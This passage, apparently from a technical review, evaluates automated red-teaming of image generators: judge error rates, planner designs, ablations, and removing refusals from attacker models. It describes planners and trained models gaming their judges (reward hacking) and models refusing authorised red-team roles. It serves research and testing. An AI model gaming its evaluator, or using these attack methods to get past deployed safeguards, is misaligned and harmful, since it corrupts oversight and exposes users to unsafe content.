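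All nine models are now old, and the pairs are deliberately misleading, so current judges should do better on ordinary images. But there is more recent evidence that text can outweigh images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested how ten VLMs respond to user requests. When the written request was harmful, five of them refused more than 90% of the time, and they refused about as often whether the image was harmful, blank or missing. When only the image was harmful, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. These models were answering users and weren't told to judge images, so a judge with a written criterion may not show the same imbalance.

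A red-teaming judge's risk of error depends on what text it receives. The RISE judge sees only the criterion and the image, so a hostile prompt can't influence its verdict. A judge that also sees the original prompt has useful context, for example when an image is dangerous only as an answer to a particular question. But it may flag a harmless image because the prompt was hostile. A tester can check for this by scoring the same images with and without their prompts.

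Matched pairs can also show when a judge overlooks the part of an image that determines the correct verdict. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) combines one fixed prompt with two images that differ in a small area, so that one combination is safe and the other is not. The study uses these pairs to trace how a VLM forms its verdict internally. A red team could use similar pairs just to check whether a judge gives both combinations the same verdict, which would mean it had not used the area that differs.

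### Harm that isn't visible in any single detail

Some images are harmful because of a stereotype or an allusion, and a rule about visible content may not cover them. Judges seem likely to miss such images, but it is hard to measure how often they do.

Suppose people label 80% of a generator's images unsafe and a judge labels 70% unsafe. The judge misses at least one in eight of the images people consider unsafe, and it misses more if it also flags images people consider safe.

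Part of such a gap could come from the definition of success. If the judge's instructions also required the image to match the prompt, people would rate an unsafe image that did not match as unsafe, but the judge would not. Asking the judge about harm and prompt match separately would show how much of the gap this explains.

The overall rates also don't show how often people and the judge disagree. They would disagree on 10% of the images if people considered every image that the judge flagged to be unsafe, but on 50% if the images flagged by the judge and those people considered unsafe overlapped as little as the rates allow. A judge with a rate close to the human one could still flag many of the wrong images, so testers need to compare the verdicts image by image.

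*Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), on Google DeepMind's website, uses the term "implicitly adversarial" for prompts that look harmless but lead to unsafe or biased images. It argues that automated methods lack the knowledge of language and society needed to detect subtle failures, particularly those that affect underrepresented communities. This argument motivates a method that expands on prompts written by people, but the abstract reports no measurements of judge errors. The DIVE ratings are better evidence of the problem, because trained checkers missed many bias-related images that diverse raters had flagged.

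### Refusals to judge

Judges sometimes give no verdict. When Kharlapenko and colleagues compared 14 VLMs on 582 sexual-content images, GPT-4.1 refused 242 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to return a score 261 times. The researchers list the Claude failures as errors, so they may include technical faults.

If the judge refuses to score an image, that image may well be a violation. A program that stores the missing score as 0 would confuse this with a refusal by the target, which produces no image and means the attempt has failed.

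A study can exclude images without a score, count them as safe, or count them as unsafe. The table shows how each choice would affect the share of images counted as violations at a threshold of 0.7. The share was 37% according to human labels.

| Judge | Images without a score | Left out | Counted as safe | Counted as unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 228 | at most 12% | at most 7% | 39–46% |
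| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 249 | at most 8% | at most 5% | 43–47% |

These ranges are calculated from the published precision and recall. They can't be exact because the preprint doesn't give the number of violations among the scored images. The table also uses the number of images that never received a score, which is lower than the number of refusals or errors.

Counting refusals as unsafe brings both judges closest to the human raters' figure, but this is largely a coincidence. A judge that refused 40% of the images at random would come equally close. For a set with few violations, counting refusals this way would give a badly wrong figure.

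Recall can change even more depending on how a study counts refusals. Suppose a set of 100 images has 40 violations, and a judge refuses to score 40 of the images, 30 of which are violations. It finds 8 of the 10 violations among the images it does score. Its recall is 80% if the study leaves out the refusals, 20% if it counts them as safe and 95% if it counts them as unsafe. The 80% figure looks respectable even though the judge gave no verdict on three quarters of the violations.

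Refusals also vary for reasons unrelated to the policy. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, refusal rates for a neutral question paired with a harmful picture ranged from 10% to 93% across the models. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that merely attaching an image to a request makes some VLMs more or less willing to answer and has no such effect on others. Changing the format of the judge's prompt could therefore change the number of missing scores.

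*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) gives another reason to keep refusals separate from verdicts. It assesses separately whether a VLM's response shows that the model recognised a hazard and whether the model withheld help. A refusal is "genuine" if it meets both conditions, and "blind" if the model declines without showing that it recognised the hazard. Counting a judge's blind refusal as an "unsafe" verdict would credit the judge with detecting a violation it may have missed.

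When a judge refuses to score an image, evaluators can record "no verdict" as a separate outcome, report how often it occurs, and send those images to people or another judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen models scored all 582 images, so refusal is avoidable on this kind of content.

### Scores that bunch near the threshold

A small change in the RISE judge's threshold can have a very large effect, even though its score appears to be on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. This table shows precision, then recall, for five judges from the same comparison.

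| Judge | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.39 | 0.96 / 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.58 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.63 / 0.92 | 0.64 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.57 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.57 / 0.90 | 0.59 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.72 |
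| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.30 | 0.98 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.13 |

Raising the threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.7 to 0.8 increases precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but lowers recall from 0.84 to 0.39. These figures imply that the judge flags about 259 images at 0.7 and only 89 at 0.8. About 170 images, or 29% of the set, therefore score at least 0.7 but below 0.8, and roughly 97 of them are violations. Only about 31 images score between 0.6 and 0.7.

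The model probably returns a few scores far more often than others, and the criterion's descriptions of intermediate scores may encourage this. The threshold of 0.7 lies at the lower edge of the largest cluster of scores. If a new version of the model gave many of the same images 0.65, the number of flags would fall sharply, even though the model might rank the images in almost the same order.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a similar cluster at lower scores, with roughly 150 images between 0.5 and 0.6. This explains much of why its recall is only 0.30 at a threshold of 0.7. The judge prompt includes an instruction to be strict and reward only a strong match with the criterion, which this model may have applied more literally than the others. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 0.70 but reduces precision to 0.63, so it only partly solves the problem.

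Pixtral Large is much less sensitive to the threshold, but its precision is poor and never rises above 0.67.

The threshold can also distort comparisons between targets. At 0.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash finds 55% of the violations in the Leonardo.ai images, 15% of those from Nano Banana Pro and 9% of those from DALL·E 3. By human label, 55% of the Leonardo.ai images and 30% of the DALL·E 3 images are violations, a ratio of about 1.8. The judge flags about 32% and 3% at 0.8, which inflates the ratio to about 11. At 0.7, it flags about 57% and 39%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

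A stricter threshold helps more in some categories than in others. For graphic violence in images from Nano Banana 2, raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers recall from 0.75 to 0.55 and improves precision from 0.38 to 0.55, which still leaves nearly half of the flags wrong.

Testers can reduce the problem by choosing the threshold on labelled images from the same target and reporting results at neighbouring values. Human review is most useful inside the cluster. If people labelled the approximately 170 images that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 and testers kept the judge's verdict on the rest, precision would be about 98% and recall would stay at 84%. This would take much less work than labelling all 582 images, but it would still miss violations that scored below 0.7.

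### Changes of style

A judge should give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four text judges. The researchers took 100 answers from language models, half of them harmful, and had another model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting hardly changed whether the answers were harmful.

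The table compares the original answers with the stories. The false negative rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge misses.

| Judge | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| HarmBench | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 → 0.12 | 0.12 → 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.18 |

The story style mainly made the first three judges miss more harmful answers. HarmBench's false negative rate rose by 0.24, so it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers. The three judges also had fewer false positives, so the style made them more lenient overall, much as a higher threshold would. But the added false negatives outnumbered the avoided false positives, so changing the threshold would probably not fully correct the problem. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter.

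Bullet points had little effect on any judge. The news style doubled HarmBench's false negative rate to 0.24 but barely changed the others. With only 50 harmful answers, differences of one or two answers mean little, and even WildGuard's increase comes from only five. Eiras and colleagues did not test a way to make the judges less sensitive to style. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard looked almost equally good on the original answers but moved in opposite directions on the stories, which shows why a judge needs checking on the styles it will evaluate.

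These rewrites were not meant to deceive the judges, but Wang, Pang and colleagues showed that people can also mislead VLM judges by deliberately altering images.

The experiment on text doesn't measure how much style affects judgments of images. A comparable test would show a judge the same scene as a photograph, a painting and a cartoon. People would have to label each version separately, because a policy may permit something in a painting that it prohibits in a photograph. The test would be especially useful before comparing generators, which often differ in their usual style. If a judge is more lenient towards paintings, a generator that produces mostly painterly images will seem safer than one that produces mostly photographic images, even if people find the same share of violations in both.

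## How models plan attack steps

The judge's errors also affect the planner. Even with a perfect judge, a rising success rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the model plans well. The system may succeed because it gets many tries, because a separate search program decides which attempts to build on, or because people wrote good starting prompts. Published studies only partly separate these explanations.

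### Three designs

ART (2024) is now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, to give advice and a text model, Llama-2-7B, to write the prompts. Each run started from a request for a picture of a cat and lasted 50 rounds of about 20 seconds each. Neither model received a score or any record of earlier rounds, so ART couldn't check whether its last change had helped or return to a better earlier attempt.

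The VLM's training also did little to make it use the image. Each example showed an image and its prompt, and the correct answer was advice on moving towards a different prompt. Llama 3 had written that advice using only the two prompts and a category name. The VLM could therefore have learned most of the task from the text alone, and the main experiments don't test whether it did.

*Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* presents FGPI, a 2025 system. FGPI starts from the same VLM as ART, but uses one model to both read the image and write the prompt. In each round, the model receives the latest prompt, the image, the target category and detectors' labels of "safe" or "unsafe" for the prompt and the image. It returns an analysis, advice and a new prompt. The loop ends when the detectors label the prompt safe but the image unsafe, or when it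 reaches the maximum number of rounds.

FGPI's training data consisted of more than 6,000 example conversations. A VLM described each image, and a text model wrote the analysis from that description, so the images had at least some influence on what FGPI learned. The model can give its analysis, advice and new prompt in one reply or over three exchanges. Using three exchanges had no consistent benefit. One reply did slightly better on a set of 560 starting prompts (77.9% success against 75.7%), and three exchanges did better on another set of 231 (78.4% against 72.3%).

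RISE's text-only planner revises a set of reusable instructions, which a prompt writer uses to produce many different prompts. Qwen3-32B, an open model, does both jobs. For each revision, the planner receives the current instructions, recent prompts with their scores, the judge's reasons, and notes summarising what has worked elsewhere in the search.

A conventional program makes many of the other decisions. It keeps 16 separate groups of instructions, with up to 50 sets in each, and chooses which set the model should revise next. Kharlapenko and colleagues give each set this weight in the draw:

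*w* = σ(10 × (*F* − median *F*)) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

*F* is the set's score, *n* is the number of times the program has already chosen it, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An unused set that scores 0.1 above the median has a weight of 0.73. After one revision its weight falls to 0.37, below the 0.50 of an unused set at the median. The rule spreads the search over many sets of instructions without the model deciding anything.

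The program also abandons a revised set early if it does clearly worse than its parent, and it moves some sets between groups. After 2,500 calls to the target, it freezes the best five sets and uses another 1,500 calls on them, giving more calls to those that keep scoring well.

| | ART | FGPI | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the image | The VLM that gives advice | The VLM that plans and writes | The judge only |
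| Feedback to the planner | The image | The image and "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts | Scores and written reasons |
| Memory | The latest prompt | The latest prompt and its results | An archive of instructions, recent results and shared notes |
| Output | Advice, then one prompt | Analysis, advice and one prompt | Revised instructions, then many prompts |
| What decides which attempt to build on | Always the latest | Always the latest | A selection rule |

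Newer systems tend to remember more from earlier attempts. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the judge labels, scores and categorizes the prompt and the image separately, with reasons for each, and the system keeps the earlier prompts whose unsafe images scored highest.

*ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses planning against VLMs that answer in text. Its planner stores its best attempts by type of risk and type of attack, so that one successful approach doesn't fill the memory. To try new approaches, it sometimes works without the memory, but less often as the memory fills. ARMS exceeded a 90% success rate against Claude 4 Sonnet in three evaluations, as scored by its judge. The judge reads written answers, so this result is weak evidence of how well the planner would do against an image generator.

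### Planning or just more tries

FGPI's success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 rises from 30.4% with the original prompts to 98.8% after ten rounds of rewriting. This looks like rapid improvement, but a series of attempts that never improved would produce almost the same figures. With the same independent chance *p* at every attempt, the earlier formula for several images per prompt gives this share of successful runs after *r* rounds:

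1 − (1 − *p*)^(*r* + 1)

The table compares this formula with the published results for runs that began with human-written prompts and for runs in which FGPI wrote the first prompt.

| Rounds of rewriting | FGPI, human-written start | Constant 30.4% chance | FGPI, own start | Constant 38.2% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 49.1% | 51.5% | 53.9% | 61.8% |
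| 3 | 77.9% | 76.5% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 98.1% | – | – |

FGPI's planner may still help by turning a failed prompt into one with an average chance of success. Some starting prompts are harder than others, so repeating failed prompts would do worse than the formula predicts. But nothing in the figures suggests that later rounds benefit from what earlier rounds revealed. A better comparison would have the same model write new prompts without feedback until it had used the same number of images.

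The results on DALL·E 3 raise a similar doubt. Overall success, as judged by the detectors, rose from 56% to 86% after three rounds. For sexual content, which the FGPI team thinks OpenAI moderates more strictly, successes rose only from 5 to 6 of 20 runs. If each run had consisted of four independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, about 14 of the 20 would have succeeded. The figures are rough because there were only 20 runs, but the extra rounds seem to have helped least on the hardest target.

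Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, tested whether retrying explains the gains of systems that plan and refine ordinary images. Their baseline took the strongest generator available to each system and retried until a ready-made checker accepted an image, within the system's own budget. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, simple retries equalled one planning system (0.962 against 0.96) and recovered 63% to 90% of another's gain, depending on the checker. On the newer GenEval 2, however, choosing the best of five images scored 15 points below the second system's reported result. Planning can therefore add something that retries don't, but a study needs the retry baseline to show it.

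### What RISE's ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the difference. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran their ablations on a local test system that combined the open generator FLUX.2-klein-9B with OpenAI's moderation service at a strict setting. Each version had 2,500 calls to the target. Success rates are per prompt, at the usual Gemini threshold of 0.7.

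| Version | Judge-scored success |
|---|---:|
| Full method | 3.67% |
| The search evolves individual prompts instead of instructions | 0.9% |
| Minimal starting instruction and no guidelines for revising it | 0.3% |

Each rate comes from a single run and relies on the judge's scores, without human confirmation. At three images per prompt, 2,500 calls cover about 830 prompts, so the full method had about 31 successes and the two reduced versions had about eight (0.9%) and three (0.3%). Three separate runs of the full method averaged 4.75%, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The full method's advantage is much larger than this variation, but the difference between the reduced versions is too small to rank them.

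The search program and the model stayed the same when the search revised individual prompts instead of sets of instructions, so that change explains the fall to 0.9%. Kharlapenko and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. Prompts from one set of instructions varied more than individually evolved prompts, with about twice as many distinct word pairs per attempt. A set of instructions also gets a more reliable score, because the program tests it on many prompts but scores an individual prompt on only three images.

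The version with a minimal start both replaced the starting instruction and removed human-written guidance on how to vary the instructions, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Still, the result suggests that much of the useful knowledge came from people. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that the model can't write an effective red-teaming prompt by default. That conclusion seems at odds with their statement that the only human input to RISE is the criteria and three to five short scene descriptions.

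Smaller runs tested other parts of the search, starting from a success rate of 2.87%:

- When the program scored instructions by the average of all their prompts instead of the best few, success fell to 0.92%. Most prompts fail, so an average mainly rewards instructions that avoid blocks.
- When the groups stopped exchanging instructions, it fell to 0.56%.
- When the planner received only the criterion and no scene descriptions, it fell to 0.20%.
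- When the program updated the shared notes every three steps instead of every seven, it fell to 2.06%, a difference that could be chance.

Changing the model mattered much less. In the same kind of run, Qwen reached 3.67%, two DeepSeek models reached 3.2% to 3.3%, and Gemma 3 27B reached 2.8%. These results suggest that, among similarly capable models, the search procedure and written guidance account for most of the differences in success. All of the models compared here are capable, so the results may not hold for weaker ones.

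The wording of the planner's instructions can also distort a comparison between models. One of White Circle's models reached 5.49% with neutral instructions but 1.9% with instructions tuned for Qwen. If a study gives every planner the same instructions, a low score may only mean that the instructions suited another model better.

None of the published ablations removes the judge's written reasons or replaces the model's revisions with random ones. It is therefore unclear how much the planner's results depend on the feedback and how much they depend on keeping revisions that happen to score well.

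### Dependence on human-written prompts

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined RPG-RT, a 2025 method that trains a separate attacker for each target. It began with 33 human-written prompts. After about 5,000 calls to the target, its prompts still had an average similarity of 0.81 to the ones they came from, where 1 means the same content. For RISE, the figures were 0.54 to 0.64, depending on how the prompts were grouped. When the team gave RPG-RT simpler starting prompts, it had no successes by Gemini's scores. Its results therefore depended heavily on the original human-written prompts.

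The FGPI results seem to contradict this, since the system did about as well when it wrote its own first prompts (80.2% against 77.9% after three rounds). But starting prompts matter little when success is already common, and in those tests, which used Stable Diffusion 2.1 without an external filter, nearly a third of the original prompts produced a flagged image.

Success was much rarer on the protected local system. Kharlapenko and colleagues built their own version of FGPI because they found no usable code or data, and they collected training examples from 312 human-written scenes. Under a permissive filter, 1,444 calls produced 51 images that Gemini counted as violations. Under the strict filter, 1,550 calls produced three, too few for a model to learn much about what works. The starting material accounted for most of the few successes.

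### From a permissive filter to a strict one

The same local system made it possible to test directly whether a trained attacker copes with stronger protection. Only the threshold of the output filter changed. The permissive filter blocked an image if the moderation service scored its sexual content at 0.85 or higher, and the strict filter blocked an image at 0.05 or higher.

The team tested its version of FGPI and Curiosity, which trains a text model by rewarding it for successful prompts. Both methods trained on Gemini's scores. The rates are shares of images, while RISE's are per prompt, so they aren't directly comparable.

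| Attacker | Trained and tested under the permissive filter | Trained under the permissive filter, tested under the strict one | Trained and tested under the strict filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGPI-style model | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

Without training, the FGPI-style model reached 2.5% under the permissive filter, so training did help there, but none of the gain carried over. FGPI's zero came from 75 prompts with five rewrites each. If each rewrite produced one image, a true success rate of up to about 0.8% would still be consistent with finding no successes in 375 images.

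RISE found some violations when it searched under the strict filter from the start, so the filter did not make them impossible. This is evidence that a broad search can overcome a shortage of early successes. It doesn't show that RISE transfers between filters, because the team didn't run this test on RISE. A related experiment gives reason for caution about transfer. Further training of White Circle's own prompt writer raised its local success rate from 3.91% to 6.82%, but on DALL·E 3 the version with that training scored 5.35% and the version without it scored 6.19%.

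FGPI's own transfer results are much more favourable. Of the prompts that succeeded on one open generator, 70% to 88% also succeeded on another. However, these tests moved finished prompts between generators without external filters. They show that the generators share weaknesses, but they are poor evidence of how well an attacker will do against a commercial product, whose filters may be much stricter than any the attacker was trained against.

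### Does the planner need to see the image?

The best way to measure the VLM's contribution is to run the same planner with and without the image, keeping the model, memory, starting material, judge scores and number of calls to the target the same. Any consistent difference in success then comes from the image. An equal number of calls is essential because, as the FGPI figures show, a few extra rounds can raise success by tens of percentage points even if the planner learns nothing.

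Two further versions would make the result easier to interpret. One would give the planner an image from an unrelated attempt, since attaching any picture can change how some VLMs respond. The other would replace the image with a written description, as RISE does through its judge. If the description worked equally well, the planner could be a text model, though the system would still need a VLM to look at images.

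Neither ART nor FGPI includes this comparison in its main experiments. The nearest substitute is FGPI's comparison with FLIRT, an earlier method whose text model receives scores but no images. FLIRT succeeded in 70.0% of cases and FGPI in 77.9%. If only prompts that the detectors classified as safe count, the rates fall to 31.8% for FLIRT and 76.6% for FGPI.

These figures can't isolate the effect of the image. The team had fine-tuned FGPI for the task but not FLIRT. FGPI could also rewrite each starting prompt up to three times, while FLIRT ran 80 iterations in each category from four examples. FGPI's training explicitly taught it to keep its prompts acceptable to detectors, which could explain much of the larger gap.

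Comparing FGPI with ART doesn't settle the question either, because both planners see images. FGPI reached 77.9% and ART 56.4% in the FGPI team's tests. Li and colleagues argued that a single VLM would do worse than their pair of models, but reported no test of this. FGPI's result casts doubt on this argument, although its detector feedback and different training data could also explain the difference.

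Work on other tasks shows that the comparison is feasible. *Text2Vis* (2025), a benchmark for making charts from written requests, tested a system that received feedback on its answer, code and finished chart. Removing any one kind of feedback made the results significantly worse. Visual feedback may help less in red-teaming, where many attempts end in a refusal and leave no image to examine.

### Planners that decline the role

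Many models with safety training refuse to help plan attacks, even for an authorised test. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 and most other language models would not write the advice needed for their training data. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced two older methods, the commercial models in the original designs refused, so the team used a modified Qwen model. The reproductions therefore differed somewhat from the published systems.

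How often models refuse varies greatly between families. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained text models to act as both attacker and defender. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused the attacker's role 25.27% of the time, while three Qwen models did so less than 0.11% of the time. A comparison of planners could therefore underestimate the ability of a model that refuses a quarter of the time.

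Researchers often avoid refusals by choosing models with little safety training. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) instead removed the refusals from every attacker through further training before comparing their abilities. The main RISE results also come from a public version of Qwen3-32B with its refusals removed. Removing refusals makes experiments possible but can introduce another error. Further training on successful prompts did not improve the modified Qwen model, and Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that removing the refusals had left its abilities uneven.

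The RISE study offers one hint that results from such models understate what other models could do. On DALL·E 3, the modified Qwen model found too few useful violations involving self-injury and graphic violence. The team switched to GPT-4.1, which accepted the role only after special prompting to overcome its refusals. With GPT-4.1, judge-scored success was 1.8% for self-injury and 10.1% for graphic violence. The team published no matching rates for Qwen, so how much the switch helped is unknown. GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, and none of these studies measures how well those models would plan if they accepted the task.

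## What happens when the planner is rewarded by the judge

A planner that keeps whatever the judge scores highly also keeps acceptable images that the judge wrongly scores as violations. The reported success rate can then rise without any increase in real violations, which is called judge exploitation. Selection alone can cause this, because a program that generates many images and keeps the highest-scoring one will eventually keep a false positive. The system can also learn which acceptable images the judge over-scores and produce more of them.

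Wahi's theoretical comparison of these routes, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), points out that a system can learn without any change to its model by adding what worked to its written instructions. RISE's planner does this.

### Selecting the best of many outputs

Suppose every image in a batch is acceptable, and the judge wrongly flags an acceptable image with probability *f*. It passes one image with probability 1 − *f*. If its errors are independent, it passes all *n* images with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false alarm is:

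1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable images (*f* = 5%), the chance of at least one false alarm is 14.3% for three acceptable images and 92.3% for fifty. A study that counts a prompt as successful if any of its images is flagged would therefore report a violation in more than nine out of ten batches of fifty acceptable images.

Images from the same prompt look alike, so the judge tends to make the same mistake on several of them. The table compares independent errors with two invented patterns of correlated errors, each with an average false positive rate of 5%.

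| Pattern of errors | False alarm in 3 images | False alarm in 50 images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 14.3% | 92.3% |
| One prompt in ten has a rate of 41%, the rest 1% | 10.6% | 45.5% |
| Same verdict on every image from a prompt | 5% | 5% |

Correlation makes selection less misleading but gives the planner more to learn. In the middle row, a planner that keeps using the one prompt in ten gets false alarms on 41% of its images, about eight times the average rate.

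Repeated sampling also finds real violations, but a weak check can inflate the count. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested language models by sending them the same harmful requests several times. The success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a stricter judge evaluated the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

### Learning what the judge over-scores

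Which of a judge's flaws a system learns to exploit depends on the system as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model's verdict as the only reward. Some of these judges accept answers with no content, such as a single opening brace. Lyu and colleagues predicted which empty pattern the model would exploit first by calculating each pattern's "exposure":

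exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is the share of answers that follow the pattern, and *f* is the judge's false positive rate on those answers. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only six.

The same calculation applies to the cook with sauce on both hands. If a planner's images show such a scene in 20% of attempts and the judge wrongly flags 30% of those images, the planner gets six false rewards per 100 attempts. A different scene that appears in only 2% of attempts, but that the judge wrongly flags 80% of the time, gives 1.6. Someone auditing the judge alone would rank the second scene as the more serious flaw, although the planner is more likely to learn to produce the first.

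Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how exploitable a judge is. Lyu and colleagues compared a 97.9% accurate judge with the 93.3% accurate model it was made from. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and a wrong answer that the judge accepted was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Well-protected image generators create similar conditions. If 1% of images are violations and the judge has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, about seven out of eight rewards are false.

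These experiments don't show how often exploitation arises naturally. Lyu and colleagues had to add the empty patterns to the model's earlier training because the model almost never produced them by itself. In control runs without this addition, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

Prompt optimisation can have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with the judge's preferred vocabulary. In what appears to be the same case, Wahi reports that the judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

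*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also reports that a judge's agreement with human labels fell from 80% on the small set used to tune it to 51.9% on the full set. A tuned judge may therefore need new human labels when a search moves to a different kind of image.

A system can also learn from a judge's false negatives. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or decline. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Llama-3.1-8B then declined 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. Judge errors that followed no such pattern mostly affected only the questions on which they occurred. A planner could likewise abandon a whole type of real violation because its judge kept missing it, making the target look safer than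 it is.

### Earlier attack methods rescored

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested whether earlier methods had really learned to produce violations. They ran three of these methods with the original or similar rewards, then rescored the runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the strict criterion.

| Method | Success by the original type of judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curiosity-driven red-teaming | 100% | 0% |
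| FGPI, reimplemented | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images from 990 calls (0.3%) |

Curiosity's fall from 100% to zero is the most striking result. Gemini misses some violations, but it found at least 70% of them in the labelled nudity sets, so its misses can't explain the drop. The attacker had evidently learned to satisfy its original judge, an image classifier from FalconsAI, without meeting the criterion.

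The FGPI figures are easy to compare because both columns use the same 75 prompts. But they come from the team's own version of FGPI, so they are good evidence about this type of training but weaker evidence about the published system.

The two figures for RPG-RT, 52% and 0.3%, have different denominators. Each of the 33 prompts received 30 calls, and the original measure counted a prompt as successful if NudeNet flagged any resulting image. Gemini's three images came from one to three prompts, so its rate per prompt is between 3% and 9%. The fall from 52% is still large, but much smaller than a fall to 0.3%.

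Selection alone could explain much of RPG-RT's original figure. If all 30 calls returned an acceptable image and NudeNet's errors were independent, a false positive rate of 2.4% would make 52% of prompts look successful. NudeNet wrongly flagged about two of the 136 acceptable images in the DALL·E 3 nudity set, or 1.5%. At that rate, about 36% of prompts would look successful. This calculation is rough because DALL·E 3 blocks some calls and the labelled set was not a random sample, but even a judge with few false positives can inflate a result based on 30 tries.

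Poor judging doesn't explain every failure on DALL·E 3. Kharlapenko and colleagues also reproduced SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, which succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on local generators by their own measures. On DALL·E 3 they scored zero by both their own judges and human review, probably because its protection is stronger.

### Using the calibrated judge as the reward

Kharlapenko and colleagues then retrained the three methods with Gemini's scores as the reward. The figures below are shares of images that Gemini scored 0.7 or higher.

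| Method and target | Original type of reward | Gemini as reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Curiosity, local system with a permissive filter | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| FGPI-style training, same local system | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| RPG-RT, DALL·E 3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

All three attackers improved with better rewards, which changed what they learned. The original reward had barely helped the FGPI-style model, which already scored 2.5% before any training.

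However, Gemini supplied both the reward and the final score, and people didn't check the results. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning Gemini's errors. Gemini wrongly flagged about 13% of acceptable images in three of the labelled nudity sets, so an attacker that produced only such borderline images could in principle reach 13.0% without a single violation. This is unlikely, but measuring how much of the improvement is real would require human labels.

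RISE provides a better test because people reviewed the images behind its main nudity results. The program first searches for good instructions and then concentrates on the five highest-scoring sets. Between the first stage and the second, the share of flagged prompts that people confirmed rose from 44% to 55% on DALL·E 3 and from 56% to 60% on Nano Banana 2. It stayed at about 65% on GPT-Image-2, though each stage there had only about 20 to 25 flagged prompts. If the top sets had scored well mainly by exploiting Gemini, the confirmed share should have fallen.

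These shares, calculated from the published rates, suggest that concentrating on high scores did not make exploitation worse. They can't rule out exploitation earlier in the search, and a large minority of the flagged prompts were still false alarms. The search exploited the judge during pilot runs, and the team revised the criteria in response. The later results may be better partly because those revisions had already closed the easiest loopholes.

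### A large audit of text judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) examines the same problem with many more human labels, but only for text. The researchers collected 6,642 labels on answers from four language models under five attacks and compared the labels with the verdicts of four safety judges.

The judges were often little better than chance. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct harmful requests and on 58% of the answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A different threshold would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer from Llama higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

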